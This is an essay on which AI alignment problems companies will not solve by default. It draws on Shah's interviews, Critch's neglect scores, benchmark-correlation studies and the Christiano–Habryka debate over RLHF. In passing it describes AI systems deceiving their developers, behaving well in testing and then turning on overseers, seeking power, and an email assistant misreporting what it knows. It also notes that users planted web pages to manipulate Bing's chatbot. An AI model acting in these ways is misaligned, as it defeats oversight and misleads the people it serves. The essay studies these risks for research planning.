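# Choosing alignment problems that ordinary machine learning will not solve by default

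## Shah's argument and the choice it poses

AI alignment is the part of AI safety research that deals with systems that competently do something their designers did not intend. People who enter the field because they fear a catastrophe must choose among many problems, and the best choice depends partly on what others will do. A company that sells a chatbot has a commercial incentive to stop it from ignoring instructions or insulting people, because customers, regulators or the press will punish failures they can see. Other failures may stay hidden until a system is powerful enough to do great damage. A common rule is therefore to leave the visible failures to the companies and work on the rest.

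Following the rule requires forecasting which problems will be solved by default, meaning fixed well enough, and in time, without extra work by people motivated by catastrophic risk. One influential argument that many will be comes from Rohin Shah, who in 2019 was a doctoral student at the Center for Human-Compatible AI in Berkeley. On 6 August 2019 he spoke with Asya Bergal and Robert Long of AI Impacts, a group that studies the future course of AI, and with Sara Haxhia, an independent researcher. AI Impacts published the transcript as *Conversation with Rohin Shah*.

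### The interview of August 2019

Bergal asked Shah how likely things were to go well by default, with no more safety research from people like those in the room. He said 80 to 90%, settled on 90%, and added that 90% felt far too confident. AI Impacts calls the figure extremely rough and describes it as the chance that advanced AI will not cause human extinction even without further intervention from longtermists. Longtermists give great moral weight to the long-run future, so they put a high priority on preventing extinction.

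Shah's estimate covers only AI systems that pursue goals other than ours and work against humans to reach them. It leaves out other routes to disaster, such as a slow handover of the economy to AI without any deception, which he said still looked possible. He also imagined the safety field vanishing but its existing results and conscientious AI researchers remaining, so the 90% already includes the effect of some safety work.

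Shah's main reason for optimism was that he expected AI to improve gradually. If systems go from twice human ability to three times and then four times, they will probably fail in ways that don't cause extinction before they fail in ways that do, and researchers will learn from the early failures and correct them. Gradual here means that the steps are small, though they could follow one another quickly. If AI instead jumped within a week from below human level to vastly above it, Shah put the chance of doom at about 70%, a number he trusted even less than his others.

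The argument from gradual progress is weakest on deception, because it depends on developers correctly interpreting early failures. Shah thought that extinction through misaligned AI would almost certainly involve deception, since people would switch off a system that opposed them openly. He would be very surprised if nobody had first caught an earlier system deceiving people when less was at stake. He expected a developer to notice that the system had withheld information and to investigate why. Bergal suggested that developers might not recognise what was wrong and might go on to release a bigger version. Shah found this strange but conceded that he had no particular argument against it.

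Shah gave further reasons that he ranked lower. Extinction would be as bad for the developers as for anyone else, so racing ahead for a little more power isn't worth the risk. More capable systems may become easier to interpret because they will use concepts that humans also use. He also doubted the assumption, found in the classic arguments for AI risk, that future systems would divide neatly into a fixed objective and a general intelligence that serves it. He said this doubt mostly lowered his confidence in those arguments and did little to show that AI would be safe.

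### Repairs and patches

Shah gave fairness as an example of researchers correcting a problem. Someone noticed that AI systems were treating groups of people unfairly, and a large body of research followed. Companies kept deploying the systems in the meantime, and Shah thought they were right to do so because the benefits outweighed the harm.

The example shows that a visible harm attracts researchers without any push from longtermists, but not that they go on to solve the problem, which Shah's argument also requires. Deploying a system while the research continues is defensible only as long as the harm is limited, so a problem that could cause extinction has to be solved before the dangerous system exists.

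Rohin Shah expected several people to dispute this step. They would say that companies will patch the visible symptoms of a failure, redeploy and hope that works. He did not know why their intuitions differed from his. About five months later, in *Why AI risk might be solved without additional intervention from longtermists*, an issue of his *Alignment Newsletter*, he wrote that a likely crux was whether machine learning researchers will really solve the problems or apply a "bandaid fix that doesn't scale."

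A reader of the newsletter argued for pessimism based on the history of image generation. Generative adversarial networks, a method that trains two neural networks against each other, produced compelling pictures but failed to model whole classes of images. According to this reader, researchers stopped using the older measure that exposed the gap, adopted new ones, and later addressed the problem mostly with hacks. Another participant agreed that the field often behaves this way, but only where the results do not immediately matter, and asked for a case in which a makeshift fix had caused real harm. In this participant's view, how seriously people take a problem depends on how bad it would be and how strong the evidence for it is. That reply is reasonable for failures that are easy to notice, but it helps less when a patch removes the evidence of a problem without fixing the cause.

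When asked what would change his mind, Shah named historical case studies of how people have dealt with new technologies, and analyses of how AI researchers think about and handle problems. Either could change his view of whether the AI community would deal with problems by default, which he called an important crux between himself and others. He could not think of plausible evidence that an AI would turn on people without having tried to deceive them before.

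Bergal (2019), introducing the transcript in *Rohin Shah on reasons for AI optimism*, called Shah's 90% unusually large. AI Impacts also interviewed Paul Christiano, Robin Hanson and Adam Gleave, and Shah reports in his newsletter that all four, himself included, were more optimistic that the machine learning community would try to fix the problem as evidence of it grew. In a later 80,000 Hours interview, *Rohin Shah on DeepMind*, he said that nobody has very compelling arguments that AI will be dangerous by default or that it will be safe by default. In *Rohin Shah on AGI safety*, from June 2026, he still expected developers to see many of the problems in advance.

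### What companies might miss

By 2021 Shah had joined DeepMind's technical safety team, and an interviewer asked him directly about industry. His answer, in the Future of Life Institute's *Rohin Shah on the State of AGI Safety Research in 2021* (2021), separates two things that were conflated in the 2019 interview.

Shah was sure that companies would adopt preference learning, which means training a system on evidence of what people want. Its best-known form is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). People compare an AI model's outputs, a second model called the reward model learns to predict their judgments, and developers then train the AI to produce outputs that the reward model scores highly. A language model such as OpenAI's GPT-3 had learned enough from its training text to summarise an article, but it did not reliably use what it had learned in the way people wanted. Human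 feedback could teach it to do so, which made the method appealing to companies.

Shah doubted that companies would be proactive enough to notice two kinds of hidden failure without dedicated teams looking for them. (The researcher Andrew Critch was more confident, and expected industry to solve both preference learning and robustness, the ability to cope with unfamiliar conditions.) In the first kind, the people giving feedback know less than the system does and reward the wrong thing. For example, if developers want true answers but reward whatever credible-looking websites say, they will get a system that repeats those websites even when they are wrong.

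In the other case, the feedback is correct, but the system learns an unintended goal that happens to match it in training. Shah described an experiment with CoinRun, a simple platform game. Researchers trained an agent on many levels, always with the coin at the far right. When they moved the coin, the agent still jumped over every obstacle, but it ran to the right-hand end and stayed there because it had learned to go right. Shah thought many specialists would have predicted this result, so he did not take it as strong evidence that AI systems pick up arbitrary goals. But it shows that perfect behaviour in training can be consistent with more than one goal.

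He also imagined a commercial version, in which an assistant trained with human feedback schedules meetings by email. Gmail then adds emoji polls, which everyone prefers. The assistant can use the polls, but its training rewarded whatever words got a meeting arranged by email, so it tells people that it doesn't know how the polls work. Shah claimed only that nobody could rule out a real system doing this.

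A company that judges its product by user ratings could count all of these systems as successes until conditions changed. Commercial incentives lead companies to fix the failures that somebody notices, so preference learning may be solved by default while finding its hidden failures is not. If a company finds them only because it employs a team worried about catastrophe, that does not count as solving the problem by default.

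### From the premise to a choice

In the 2019 transcript, Shah argues that much will get fixed by default. He does not spell out the advice that people often attach to this premise, that safety researchers should work on whatever is left. When Haxhia asked whether one of the open questions would change his research, he said he would need to think for longer than two minutes. At the time, he was mostly trying to get AI researchers to think about systems that work with humans, because for a while he had seen no research that looked useful for solving alignment. He based this on what the work could achieve rather than on how many others were doing it.

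The advice does follow if one adds several premises. The 90% is for the outcome as a whole, so a researcher needs a separate forecast of whether companies will fix each problem. The remaining problems must matter, and work on them must be able to make a difference and be worth doing now. Hanson shared some of the optimism but concluded that perhaps a hundred people should keep watch, while the rest of the effort should wait until there are concrete designs to work on.

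Safety work can be worthwhile even for someone who is optimistic about AI. In Shah's summary, Christiano estimated that AI risk reduces the expected value of the future by about 10%, and that a concerted effort by longtermists could cut the loss to 5%. He considered that effort very valuable.

A simple formula puts these conditions together:

value of the work = importance × (chance of a solution with the work − chance of a solution without it)

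Importance is how much better things go if somebody solves the problem. The formula measures counterfactual impact, the difference between what happens if a researcher does the work and if they don't. The numbers below are invented.

| Problem | Importance | Chance without the work | Chance with the work | Value of the work | Most that any work could add |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 10 | 90% | 91% | 0.10 | 1.0 |
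| B | 6 | 20% | 25% | 0.30 | 4.8 |
| C | 10 | 0% | 0.1% | 0.01 | 10.0 |

Problem A is more important than B, but companies will probably solve it, so work on B is worth three times as much. Problem C is as important as A and nobody else will solve it, yet work on it ranks last because the researcher can barely improve the chance of a solution. A problem is neglected to the extent that it gets little adequate work now or will have had little by the time the solution is needed. Neglect leaves room for improvement, but a particular researcher may be able to use very little of that room. The ranking can also depend on the researcher. Someone who could raise the chance of solving A by four percentage points instead of one would do more good there (0.40) than on B (0.30).

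Shah reasoned in much this way when he explained his own choice to the Future of Life Institute in 2021. On most days he thought that structural risks, which arise from the way many people, organisations and AI systems interact, were more likely than misalignment to end badly. He still worked on alignment because it seemed to have one or two core problems, so one or two solutions might remove most of the danger, whereas each structural risk would need its own remedy. Alignment also suited him much better.

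Shah comes closer to the advice itself in the newsletter issue. Gleave had listed technical problems that need solving before human-level AI, and Shah replied that he worried less about robustness or finding out what humans want, and more about how to build a system that is trying to do what its users want. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (Shah, Irpan and colleagues, 2025), which sets out a plan for Google DeepMind, makes a related selection. It covers misuse and misalignment. It leaves out harm that an AI causes without realising it, on the ground that testing and other standard safety engineering should make severe cases unlikely. It also leaves out structural risks, partly because an AI developer can do much less about them. The first exclusion resembles problem A and the second somewhat resembles C, although the paper was setting the scope of one company's technical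 plan, not advising independent researchers.

The same plan limits the 2019 argument by stating that developers cannot wait to observe severe harms before deciding how to prevent them. It still assumes that AI abilities will grow without large jumps, so that developers can test their methods on weaker systems first.

The chance that a problem would be solved without the work is the hardest number to estimate, because it depends on what other people will do over the coming years. Commenters on *The academic contribution to AI safety seems large*, an essay on how much safety research happens outside the effective altruism movement, disagreed about how to estimate it. One, who argues that outsiders will do much of the safety research, specified that the claim was about future work, not present work. Another expected research aimed at other goals to help little with the core problems. Counting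 a field's current researchers doesn't settle either point, because industry may enter an empty field before the solution is needed, and many researchers in a crowded field may be working on a related but different problem.

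## Forecasting which problems companies will fix

### Who pays for the failure

A company has a strong reason to fix a failure that stops it from selling a product, but much less reason to fix one that harms outsiders who can't easily tell whom to blame. A researcher can usually work out which case applies without collecting data, so this is a good place to start.

Critch reasoned this way about robustness and preference learning in a 2020 post that scored ten areas of AI research. He argued that technology companies need robustness before they can release AI products. Preference learning had long been essential to advertising, and he thought companies would keep developing it even if new training methods replaced reinforcement learning.

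He was less hopeful about harms with no single responsible party, because in most legal systems a bad outcome is easier to define and punish when somebody clearly caused it. A company will therefore deal with accidents its own product causes, at least well enough to sell it legally. When the damage comes from interactions between several companies' systems, no single company has much reason to pay for a remedy.

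| Research area | Helpfulness | Neglect, 2015 | Neglect, 2020 | Neglect, 2030 (forecast) | Helpfulness × 2020 neglect | Helpfulness × 2030 neglect |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accountability | 8 | 8 | 7 | 5 | 56 | 40 |
| Interpretability | 8 | 8 | 6 | 2 | 48 | 16 |
| Computational social choice | 7 | 7 | 5 | 4 | 35 | 28 |
| Agent foundations | 3 | 9 | 8 | 7 | 24 | 21 |
| Human-robot interaction | 6 | 5 | 4 | 3 | 24 | 18 |
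| Side-effect minimization | 4 | 6 | 5 | 4 | 20 | 16 |
| Fairness | 6 | 7 | 3 | 2 | 18 | 12 |
| Multi-agent reinforcement learning | 2 | 5 | 4 | 0 | 8 | 0 |
| Robustness | 1 | 5 | 3 | 1 | 3 | 1 |
| Preference learning | 1 | 5 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |

Helpfulness is Critch's estimate, out of 10, of how much working in an area helps prevent AI from causing a disaster on the scale of human extinction. He calls all his scores entirely subjective. The last two columns multiply helpfulness by neglect to give a rough ranking, which Critch did not do.

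Interpretability research tries to make the reasoning of AI systems understandable to people. Its neglect score for 2020 is 48, the second highest of the ten areas, but its forecast score for 2030 is only 16, which ties it for fifth. Computational social choice, which designs algorithms for making group decisions from individuals' preferences, and agent foundations, the mathematical study of what agents and decisions are, both move ahead of it. The right date to use depends on when the work will produce results. Someone planning a one-year project can use a figure close to the current one, while someone starting a doctorate should look further ahead. Preference learning does badly on either date, partly because Critch thinks that progress on it speeds up the release of powerful systems.

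Critch expected interpretability to attract many researchers because companies would want to understand their systems to develop them faster. He said this would not be his favourite use of interpretability, and that he might lose enthusiasm if all the work served commercial or military ends. Fairness already had plenty of researchers, but few of them were thinking about safety across a whole society.

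Research can also change companies' incentives. A company can dismiss a public demand as impossible if a method for meeting it is ten years away. Critch thought that the most important thing computer scientists could do for existential safety was to anticipate such demands and start publishing solutions. A company that later gives in to the pressure and fixes the problem has not done so by default, because it might have held out longer without the earlier research.

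Even a company that badly wants to fix a problem may fail. In 2022 Dan Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety, and Thomas Woodside pointed out that Tesla had not solved the problem of making its systems robust, despite using petabytes of data to do so.

### Whether better models have less of the problem

Some problems shrink as companies build more capable models, even if nobody works on them directly. Hendrycks and Woodside listed open safety problems and estimated how much general progress in AI would help with each. They thought it would barely help with adversarial robustness, the ability to withstand inputs that an attacker designs to cause mistakes, although many researchers were already working on that. They thought it would help somewhat with detecting anomalies, but that even perfect accuracy on ordinary inputs would not come close to solving the problem. They expected progress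 to make it harder to keep AI systems from seeking power, since seeking power works better for a more capable system. They saw little evidence that progress makes models more or less honest, but noted that a more capable model might be better at deception.

Hendrycks and Woodside observed that models had grown more opaque as the field moved from simple decision trees to large neural networks. This trend also goes against Shah's hope that interpretability would get easier.

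These were judgments, and two years later Hendrycks and others tried to replace them with measurements. Ren, Basart and colleagues (2024), in *Safetywashing*, collected the scores of 26 chat models on twelve tests of general ability, such as school mathematics problems and multiple-choice exams. They rescaled each test to have mean 0 and variance 1. Then they found the weighted combination of tests along which the models differed most, known as the first principal component. It accounted for about 71% of the variation, and a model's position along it served as its capability score:

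capability score of model i = (B · PC₁)ᵢ

B is the table of rescaled results, with a row for each model and a column for each test, and PC₁ is the list of weights. Ren and colleagues then ranked the models by capability and by their scores on each safety benchmark, where a higher score always meant safer. The Spearman correlation measures how well two such rankings agree, from −1 if one is the reverse of the other to 1 if they are identical. The tests of general ability had an average correlation of 0.675 with one another, and Ren and colleagues treated correlations below 0.40 as low.

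| Subject of the benchmark | Benchmark | Correlation with capability |
|---|---|---|
| Knowledge of everyday ethics | ETHICS | 0.82 |
| Avoiding common misconceptions | TruthfulQA | 0.81 |
| Giving answers that people prefer | MT-Bench | 0.79 |
| Hard science questions, used in research on oversight | GPQA | 0.78 |
| Avoiding social stereotypes | CrowS-Pairs | 0.29 |
| Resisting computer-generated attacks on safety training | GCG | −0.28 |
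| Avoiding harm and power-seeking in text games | MACHIAVELLI | −0.50 |
| Not echoing the user's preferred answer | Sycophancy | −0.67 |
| Lacking knowledge useful for biological weapons | WMDP | −0.88 |

Scores on around half of the safety benchmarks rose closely with capability. Ren and colleagues warned of "safetywashing", in which companies present ordinary progress on these benchmarks as progress in safety. They also concluded that if a benchmark really measures a safety property and its scores rise with capability, that property will probably improve in later models, so safety researchers may do more good elsewhere.

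Whether a benchmark captures the property can depend on a detail of the scoring. A model is well calibrated if its stated confidence matches how often it is right. Suppose that model A answers 60% of questions correctly and always reports 60% confidence, while model B answers 95% correctly and always reports 85%. A is perfectly calibrated and B is not. A common measure called the Brier score, for which lower is better, nevertheless favours B. For a model that always reports the same confidence, it works out as:

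Brier score = (accuracy − confidence)² + accuracy × (1 − accuracy)

A's Brier score is 0 + 0.24 = 0.24, and B's is 0.01 + 0.0475 = 0.0575. B's score is better (lower) because the second term rewards accuracy. Ren and colleagues found that, among real chat models, rankings by Brier score correlated very strongly with accuracy (0.955), while rankings by calibration error alone correlated only weakly (0.20). Someone who looked only at Brier scores would wrongly conclude that making models bigger was fixing calibration.

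The result for scalable oversight has a similar weakness. Researchers in this area look for ways to judge AI work that people cannot easily check themselves. They use GPQA's difficult questions to test whether people can get reliable answers from an AI system that knows more than they do. A higher score on those questions does not show that anyone could catch the model's mistakes. Ren and colleagues are right that the benchmark measures capability, but we can infer little from this about whether the oversight problem will shrink.

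A high correlation can also reflect deliberate work, since a company that trains a stronger model may put more effort into its behaviour too. Ren and colleagues partly addressed this by testing base models, which have not gone through chat training. The correlation for MT-Bench fell from 0.79 to 0.64, so much of the pattern remained. Companies may also fix a problem when the correlation is negative. If better models flatter users more and users complain, the company has a growing reason to act.

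The 2024 sample included models such as Llama-3 70B, which are far weaker than those of late 2026. The pattern in later tests was less regular. *Safetywashing* had reported clear declines on some measures of behaviour, but *PropensityBench* (2025), which tests how readily models acting as agents turn to dangerous capabilities, found a correlation of only about 0.10 between general ability and safety. *Safety, or Just Capability?* (Wang, Han and colleagues, 2026) studied models from 2024 and 2025. More capable models did better at retail customer-service tasks (a correlation of 0.60) but worse at avoiding blackmail and leaks in fictional scenarios (−0.44 across 21 models). With 40 models, the second correlation weakened to −0.16, and the uncertainty was too large to tell whether the relationship had really changed.

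Wang and colleagues also found that models with similar scores on knowledge tests differed in safety depending on who had developed them. Among models from the same developer, capability and safety had no consistent relationship. The study included only a few models from each developer and cannot show what caused the differences. Still, the differences are what one would expect if safety depends on a company's choices as well as on the general level of the technology.

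A more basic difficulty is that safety benchmarks with the same label often rank models quite differently. *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure* (Desai, Truong et al., 2026) found this by running 53 models on 56 benchmarks. One version of BBQ, a well-known bias test, agreed better with reasoning tests than with other bias tests, and it is often the only bias result that companies report for a new model. The question of whether bias will shrink as models improve may therefore have several answers, so researchers have to say which failure they mean before looking up a correlation.

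### What companies already publish

If developers' choices matter, their research is a more direct guide to what they will fix. For *Mapping Technical Safety Research at AI Companies*, Delaney, Guest and Williams (2024) searched for papers that Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI published between January 2022 and July 2024. They found 80 papers on how to develop AI that is unlikely to cause large-scale accidents or misuse, and sorted them into nine approaches.

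Thirty-one of the papers were about making better use of human feedback, and 19 were about mechanistic interpretability, which tries to translate the numbers inside a model into concepts that people understand. Another 10 were about robustness and 9 were about safety evaluations. The remaining 11 were spread across five other approaches. Two more approaches had no company papers: multi-agent safety, which deals with interactions between AI systems, and control, which aims to stop a model from doing harm even if it is misaligned.

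Since companies keep some research private, Delaney and colleagues also considered how each approach would affect a company's reputation, its dealings with regulators and the usefulness of its products. They described these effects without rating them numerically. RLHF makes chatbots more helpful and less likely to offend, so companies have a strong incentive to improve it. Debate, in which two AI systems argue and a person picks the winner, belongs to the same category but is much further from practical use. Delaney and colleagues expected companies to favour methods that bring quick benefits, so even the most popular category may contain neglected problems.

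They named three approaches that might progress slowly without outside support:

- Multi-agent safety, because it is hard to say which company is to blame when several systems fail together. This is Critch's argument again.
- Safety by design, the search for kinds of AI that are fundamentally safer than deep learning, because it is a long-term bet with little immediate use.
- Model organisms of misalignment, which are AI systems that researchers deliberately make deceptive or otherwise dangerous in order to study them. These bring companies little profit and some risk to their reputation.

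They did not put control on this list, and expected companies to take it up if outside researchers showed it was promising. A reader asked why they expected this, since the companies had published nothing on control and seemed to have little incentive to start. The forecast depends on outsiders doing the early work, so it does not support the view that companies would have taken up control by default.

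Anthropic wrote most of the interpretability papers counted, and Delaney and colleagues suggested that this might reflect the company's values and history more than any general commercial incentive. All three companies began partly out of concern about large-scale risks from AI. Papers written out of that concern make an area less neglected, but they are not evidence that companies will solve its problems by default.

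The data also have gaps. In *IAPS*, a forum post about the study, Stein-Perlman (2024) called counting papers crude because it ignores their quality and can miss valuable work in other forms. Arthur Conmy, an interpretability researcher at Google DeepMind, estimated in the comments that the dataset missed about half of that company's output in the field. Oscar Delaney replied that the search covered only papers on company websites and papers with certain keywords in their titles, and agreed that this was a limitation. Conmy also thought the human-feedback category was very broad, since it included almost any paper that mentioned aligning a model after its initial training. The zero for multi-agent safety is also misleading because, as the study explains, DeepMind had done relevant work that fell outside the search rules.

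*Real-World Gaps in AI Governance Research* (Strauss, Moure and colleagues, 2025) is a broader study of 9,439 generative AI papers that five companies and six American universities published between January 2020 and March 2025. It classed 1,178 of them as safety and reliability research. The companies increasingly focused on aligning and testing models before release, while their interest in bias declined. Only 4% of company papers and 6% of university papers dealt with high-risk areas of everyday use, such as medicine, finance, misinformation and persuasion. No paper in the sample covered addiction to AI systems or emotional relationships with them.

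These gaps are roughly where Critch's reasoning would predict them, since many of the harms fall on users and bystanders after the sale. Strauss and colleagues blamed both commercial incentives and the influence of people worried about extinction, who in their view had drawn attention towards speculative dangers in the models themselves. The same figures don't establish that companies are handling alignment adequately, because "alignment" includes much of the work that makes a chatbot pleasant to use.

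The two studies are also not independent, because Strauss and colleagues reused some of Delaney and colleagues' data. Strauss and colleagues also noticed that public output seemed to fall between 2023 and 2024, most steeply at Google DeepMind, possibly because the company was holding back results from competitors. So if an area has few recent papers, companies may have abandoned it, or they may now consider it valuable enough to keep secret.

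### Whether companies will act in time

Published research also reveals little about problems that will become urgent only with more capable systems. Delaney and colleagues thought that the AI of 2024 could not yet seek power in especially dangerous ways. Working on the problem brought companies little credit, and some remedies would make products less useful. Delaney and colleagues expected companies to become more interested once their systems started to show such behaviour. That would be soon enough only if the early cases were mild and left time for research, which is the assumption behind Shah's optimism.

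To forecast which problems companies will fix, some alignment researchers imagine a company that is about to build an AI system powerful enough to transform the economy, and that fears what a rival will do if it holds back. They ask what the company would do without any new ideas from safety research. It would probably rely on RLHF, and would have a fair chance of noticing both Shah's problem of raters who know less than the model and the danger that the model might behave well during testing, then act against its developers once it had real power.

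The company would probably think of some remedies on its own. It could have other AI systems help the raters, much as people already use search engines to check facts. It could stage situations in which the model seems to have a chance to take control, and see what the model does. It could also keep the model away from decisions where one bad action would be disastrous. A researcher would add very little by merely proposing these ideas, and more by finding out when AI-assisted checking fails or by making the staged situations convincing. Making them convincing is difficult because a fake is usually easier to spot than to make well.

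All this assumes that the company takes the danger seriously, can slow down a little, and uses methods similar to today's. A careless company might not use even the obvious remedies. In that case, persuading it to use them could do more good than inventing better ones.

Researchers can also affect how early a company notices a problem. If they build a model that deceives its testers under controlled conditions, they may turn a hidden danger into what the writer Wei Dai calls a legible problem, one that company leaders and policymakers can see and understand. They also give others a real failure on which to test remedies. Models built for these purposes are called model organisms, and Delaney and colleagues found just one company paper on them. They suggested that companies might fear alarming the public, inviting regulation, or becoming liable for a danger they demonstrably knew about. A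 reader of Stein-Perlman's post replied that the research could instead make regulation less likely, since failing to produce a deceptive model would be evidence that alignment is easier than people fear. But a company worried about what it might find has a reason not to look, even if it would fix the problem once somebody else had found it.

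## Whether to work on what would be solved anyway: the RLHF dispute

Companies had strong commercial reasons to develop RLHF, and in 2020 Critch already rated preference learning as barely neglected. Yet some of the people who first made RLHF work did so because they feared a catastrophe. Paul Christiano, who worked on it at OpenAI from 2017 to 2020, published a defence of his decision to work on it in 2023, soon after the company released ChatGPT. Oliver Habryka, who runs the forum LessWrong, disputed this defence, and both gave rough estimates of the harm from that work.

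### Christiano's case for starting early

Christiano expected somebody to build RLHF eventually, but he wanted it sooner because he thought harder methods depended on it. In his view, the simplest plausible way to align an AI is for people, perhaps with AI help, to judge its actions by their likely consequences and train it towards the actions they rate highly. He saw two ways for this to fail. People may judge the consequences badly, or the system may behave well until it can overpower its overseers, which researchers call a treacherous turn.

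One remedy that interested him was iterated amplification, in which people use AI assistants to break a hard question into easier ones. Like debate, it is a form of scalable oversight. It also trains a model on expensive human judgments, as RLHF does. Before 2017, most machine learning researchers he spoke to thought such training was impractical, so they had little interest in how it might fail in a very capable system.

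Christiano therefore set out to show that RLHF worked. He considered having an algorithm stand in for the human raters, but his manager, Dario Amodei, persuaded him that real people would be more convincing. The first project succeeded, though a language-model prototype in mid-2017 did not look promising enough to scale up. Geoffrey Irving, who wanted to start with RLHF and move on to debate, built a larger team in 2018. It finished its first language-model project the following year and later began working on simple tasks in which people needed AI systems to handle some steps.

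Christiano argued that early work on RLHF made later research easier to justify and test. Few people will fund a remedy for a speculative flaw in RLHF if nobody has built RLHF or seen the flaw. He also thought that much of the older alignment research was necessary only if RLHF needed impractical amounts of human feedback, so finding out how much it needed would help researchers set priorities.

He warned that progress on RLHF does not automatically count as progress on alignment. Anyone proposing such research should be able to argue that it addresses an important failure. He favoured work on getting correct answers where human raters can't easily judge them, on preventing rare but disastrous errors, and on cases where a model seems to contain information that is missing from its answers to users. He also wanted researchers to produce small, controlled examples of treacherous turns.

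In the discussion that followed, Christiano said the objection he found most compelling was that safety researchers could have waited for others to build RLHF and spent the time on approaches that suit small models. He had expected debate and similar methods to start working on models the size of Curie, one of the smaller versions of GPT-3, but they needed models roughly 100 times larger. This is a serious concession, because his main reason for doing RLHF early was to get started on what came after it.

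### The cost in faster AI progress

Habryka objected that RLHF had helped make AI profitable. He credited it with most of ChatGPT's success, and he estimated that ChatGPT had done as much for capabilities research as an extra $10 billion of investment, partly by setting off a race between Google and Microsoft.

Christiano at first called the figure unreasonable. If one product gets credit for $10 billion, he argued, then GPT-3, better chips, Google's decisions and many other causes deserve similar credit, and together they will explain far more than the actual variation in investment. Habryka replied with a breakdown. He guessed that total AI investment in 2023 was $200–500 billion, that it varied by about 50% depending on the year, and that about half of this variation depended on which products succeeded:

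variation due to products = 0.5 × 0.5 × ($200 to $500 billion) = $50 to $125 billion

On these figures, $10 billion is 8–20% of the variation due to products and 2–5% of total investment. Christiano had not realised that Habryka was defining AI investment so broadly, and said he would probably accept 2–5%. He also corrected his own objection, since independent causes combine by adding their variances rather than the sizes of their effects. If investment has a standard deviation of $100 billion, 100 independent causes can each contribute $10 billion, because 100 × 10² = 100².

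They still disagreed about the money's effect. Christiano thought the ChatGPT release would make artificial general intelligence (AGI) arrive one to four weeks sooner. AGI here means AI that can do most intellectual work as well as people. Habryka put the effect at 8 to 16 weeks. He thought the new money went more directly towards AGI than most AI investment, so each dollar might speed up AGI three to five times as much. He also saw a small chance that ChatGPT had made the race between companies much worse.

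These numbers are all guesses about the impact of ChatGPT as a whole. Habryka attributed at least half of that impact to RLHF, which would make RLHF's share at least four to eight weeks. Christiano guessed that his own work on RLHF and early language models had brought powerful AI forward by a few days. He thought safety-minded people had done more harm by helping to train language models at all.

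Habryka worried even more about the number of companies competing, because he thought Google and Microsoft were less careful and harder to regulate than the existing AI labs. A reader replied that large companies often welcome rules that smaller rivals can't afford to follow, and that sudden visible progress might make the public more supportive of regulation.

Much of the argument was about how much RLHF contributed to ChatGPT's success. OpenAI had trained an earlier model, text-davinci-002, on examples of good answers, and had used RLHF for its successor, text-davinci-003. Christiano had seen only modest differences between them, though other participants noted that the two models might also differ in their training data. Christiano gave more credit to ChatGPT's free and convenient interface, its training as a conversational assistant, and improvements in the underlying model that the public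 had not yet noticed. Habryka thought RLHF was much better at preventing the offensive answers that had ruined earlier chatbots. Even if RLHF improved the average answer only slightly, it could have made a large commercial difference by removing a few terrible ones.

Microsoft's Bing chatbot, known as Sydney, became notorious in early 2023 for its hostility to users. The writer Gwern Branwen had guessed that Microsoft trained it without RLHF, and Habryka took its behavior as evidence that RLHF made the difference between a chatbot a company could sell and one it couldn't. Christiano replied that Microsoft had simply trained Sydney badly. It often repeated itself, a fault he did not see in text-davinci-002 or Google's LaMDA, neither of which used RLHF. Sydney also read search results, and some users planted web pages to manipulate it.

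Sydney and ChatGPT differed in so many ways that comparing them reveals little about how much RLHF contributed to ChatGPT. Habryka's reading would help Christiano on another point, because if companies can't sell a chatbot without RLHF, they had a very strong reason to develop it.

It is hard to test whether they would have done so without safety researchers. Habryka pointed out that before ChatGPT no other capabilities-focused laboratory had its own RLHF system. He excluded Anthropic because many of its staff had come from OpenAI. Christiano replied that John Schulman's team built ChatGPT, and that Schulman, a specialist in reinforcement learning, would have found RLHF or something equally good. But Habryka thought Schulman was partly motivated by safety and might have avoided RLHF if someone had convinced him that it would speed up commercialisation. If Habryka was right about Schulman's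 motives, OpenAI's success does not show that RLHF would have been solved by default.

### What a head start is worth

Two of Christiano's claims in defence of RLHF seem to conflict. He argues that it deserves less blame because others would have built it, but he also says that building it did a lot of good. One reader concluded that the work either made no difference, because others would have done it anyway, or did harm by speeding up AI.

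Christiano answered that doing something sooner, or in a different way, can matter even if it was always going to happen. Suppose that companies would have developed RLHF a year later without him. His work then brought forward both its benefits and its harms by a year:

value of the head start = months gained × (benefit to safety per month − harm per month)

If others would have built RLHF soon afterwards, the early work brought it forward by only a few months, so both the good and the harm it did were small. We can't tell from this which was larger. Christiano's case depends on when the work was done. He says that his team worked on RLHF before it was a big deal commercially, so the work did little harm then, while researchers could already learn from it. His concession about model size lowers the benefit in those years too. The remaining benefits are practical experience, working software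 and some influence over the method that companies adopted. He preferred RLHF to cruder fixes because developers can change what it rewards.

Christiano also doubted that a delay would last. He thought that if AI systems stayed awkward to use, people would underestimate them for longer, then increase investment more suddenly once they noticed what the systems could do. He expected most useful safety research to happen when systems were close to being dangerous, so he did not want that period to be short.

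In *Worlds Where Iterative Design Fails*, the alignment researcher John Wentworth (2022) doubts that a head start on RLHF could change the outcome. Customers complain about faults, engineers record them, and companies train them away. If this process is enough to make AI safe, safety researchers add nothing by joining in, and if it isn't, Wentworth thinks a little more of it will almost never be enough either.

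Richard Ngo, another AI researcher, replied that alignment could turn out to be moderately difficult. RLHF might then work only because people had studied it in advance, or its early failures might lead them to something better. Wentworth considered such cases too rare to matter. Ngo answered that even if they made up only 5% of the possibilities, they might be where research does the most good. He is right that researchers should focus on the cases where effort changes the result. But they still have to weigh RLHF against other research, and Wentworth expected that any danger remaining after companies fixed the obvious faults would need different tools.

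Two researchers quoted in Transformer's *No, alignment isn’t solved* are closer to Ngo. Ryan Greenblatt thinks that the existential risk from misalignment could fall to 7% with international coordination and heavy investment in safety, because the risk is "very elastic to how much people try." Jan Leike, who took over Christiano's team at OpenAI in 2021, warned that even a solvable problem won't be solved unless someone does the work. Greenblatt's estimate assumes a large political effort as well as research, so we can't infer from it what another year of work on RLHF would achieve.

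### Whether fixing visible problems does harm

The complaint about RLHF applies to any safety research that removes an obstacle to selling AI. In 2020 Critch objected not only to preference learning but to alignment research as a whole, because earlier releases leave governments less time to agree on treaties about the use of powerful systems. He had begun to worry in 2011 that deep learning would take off before anyone had made it safe, and he now had the same worry about alignment research, which he thought usually considers one person and one AI system and neglects what happens when many people and systems interact.

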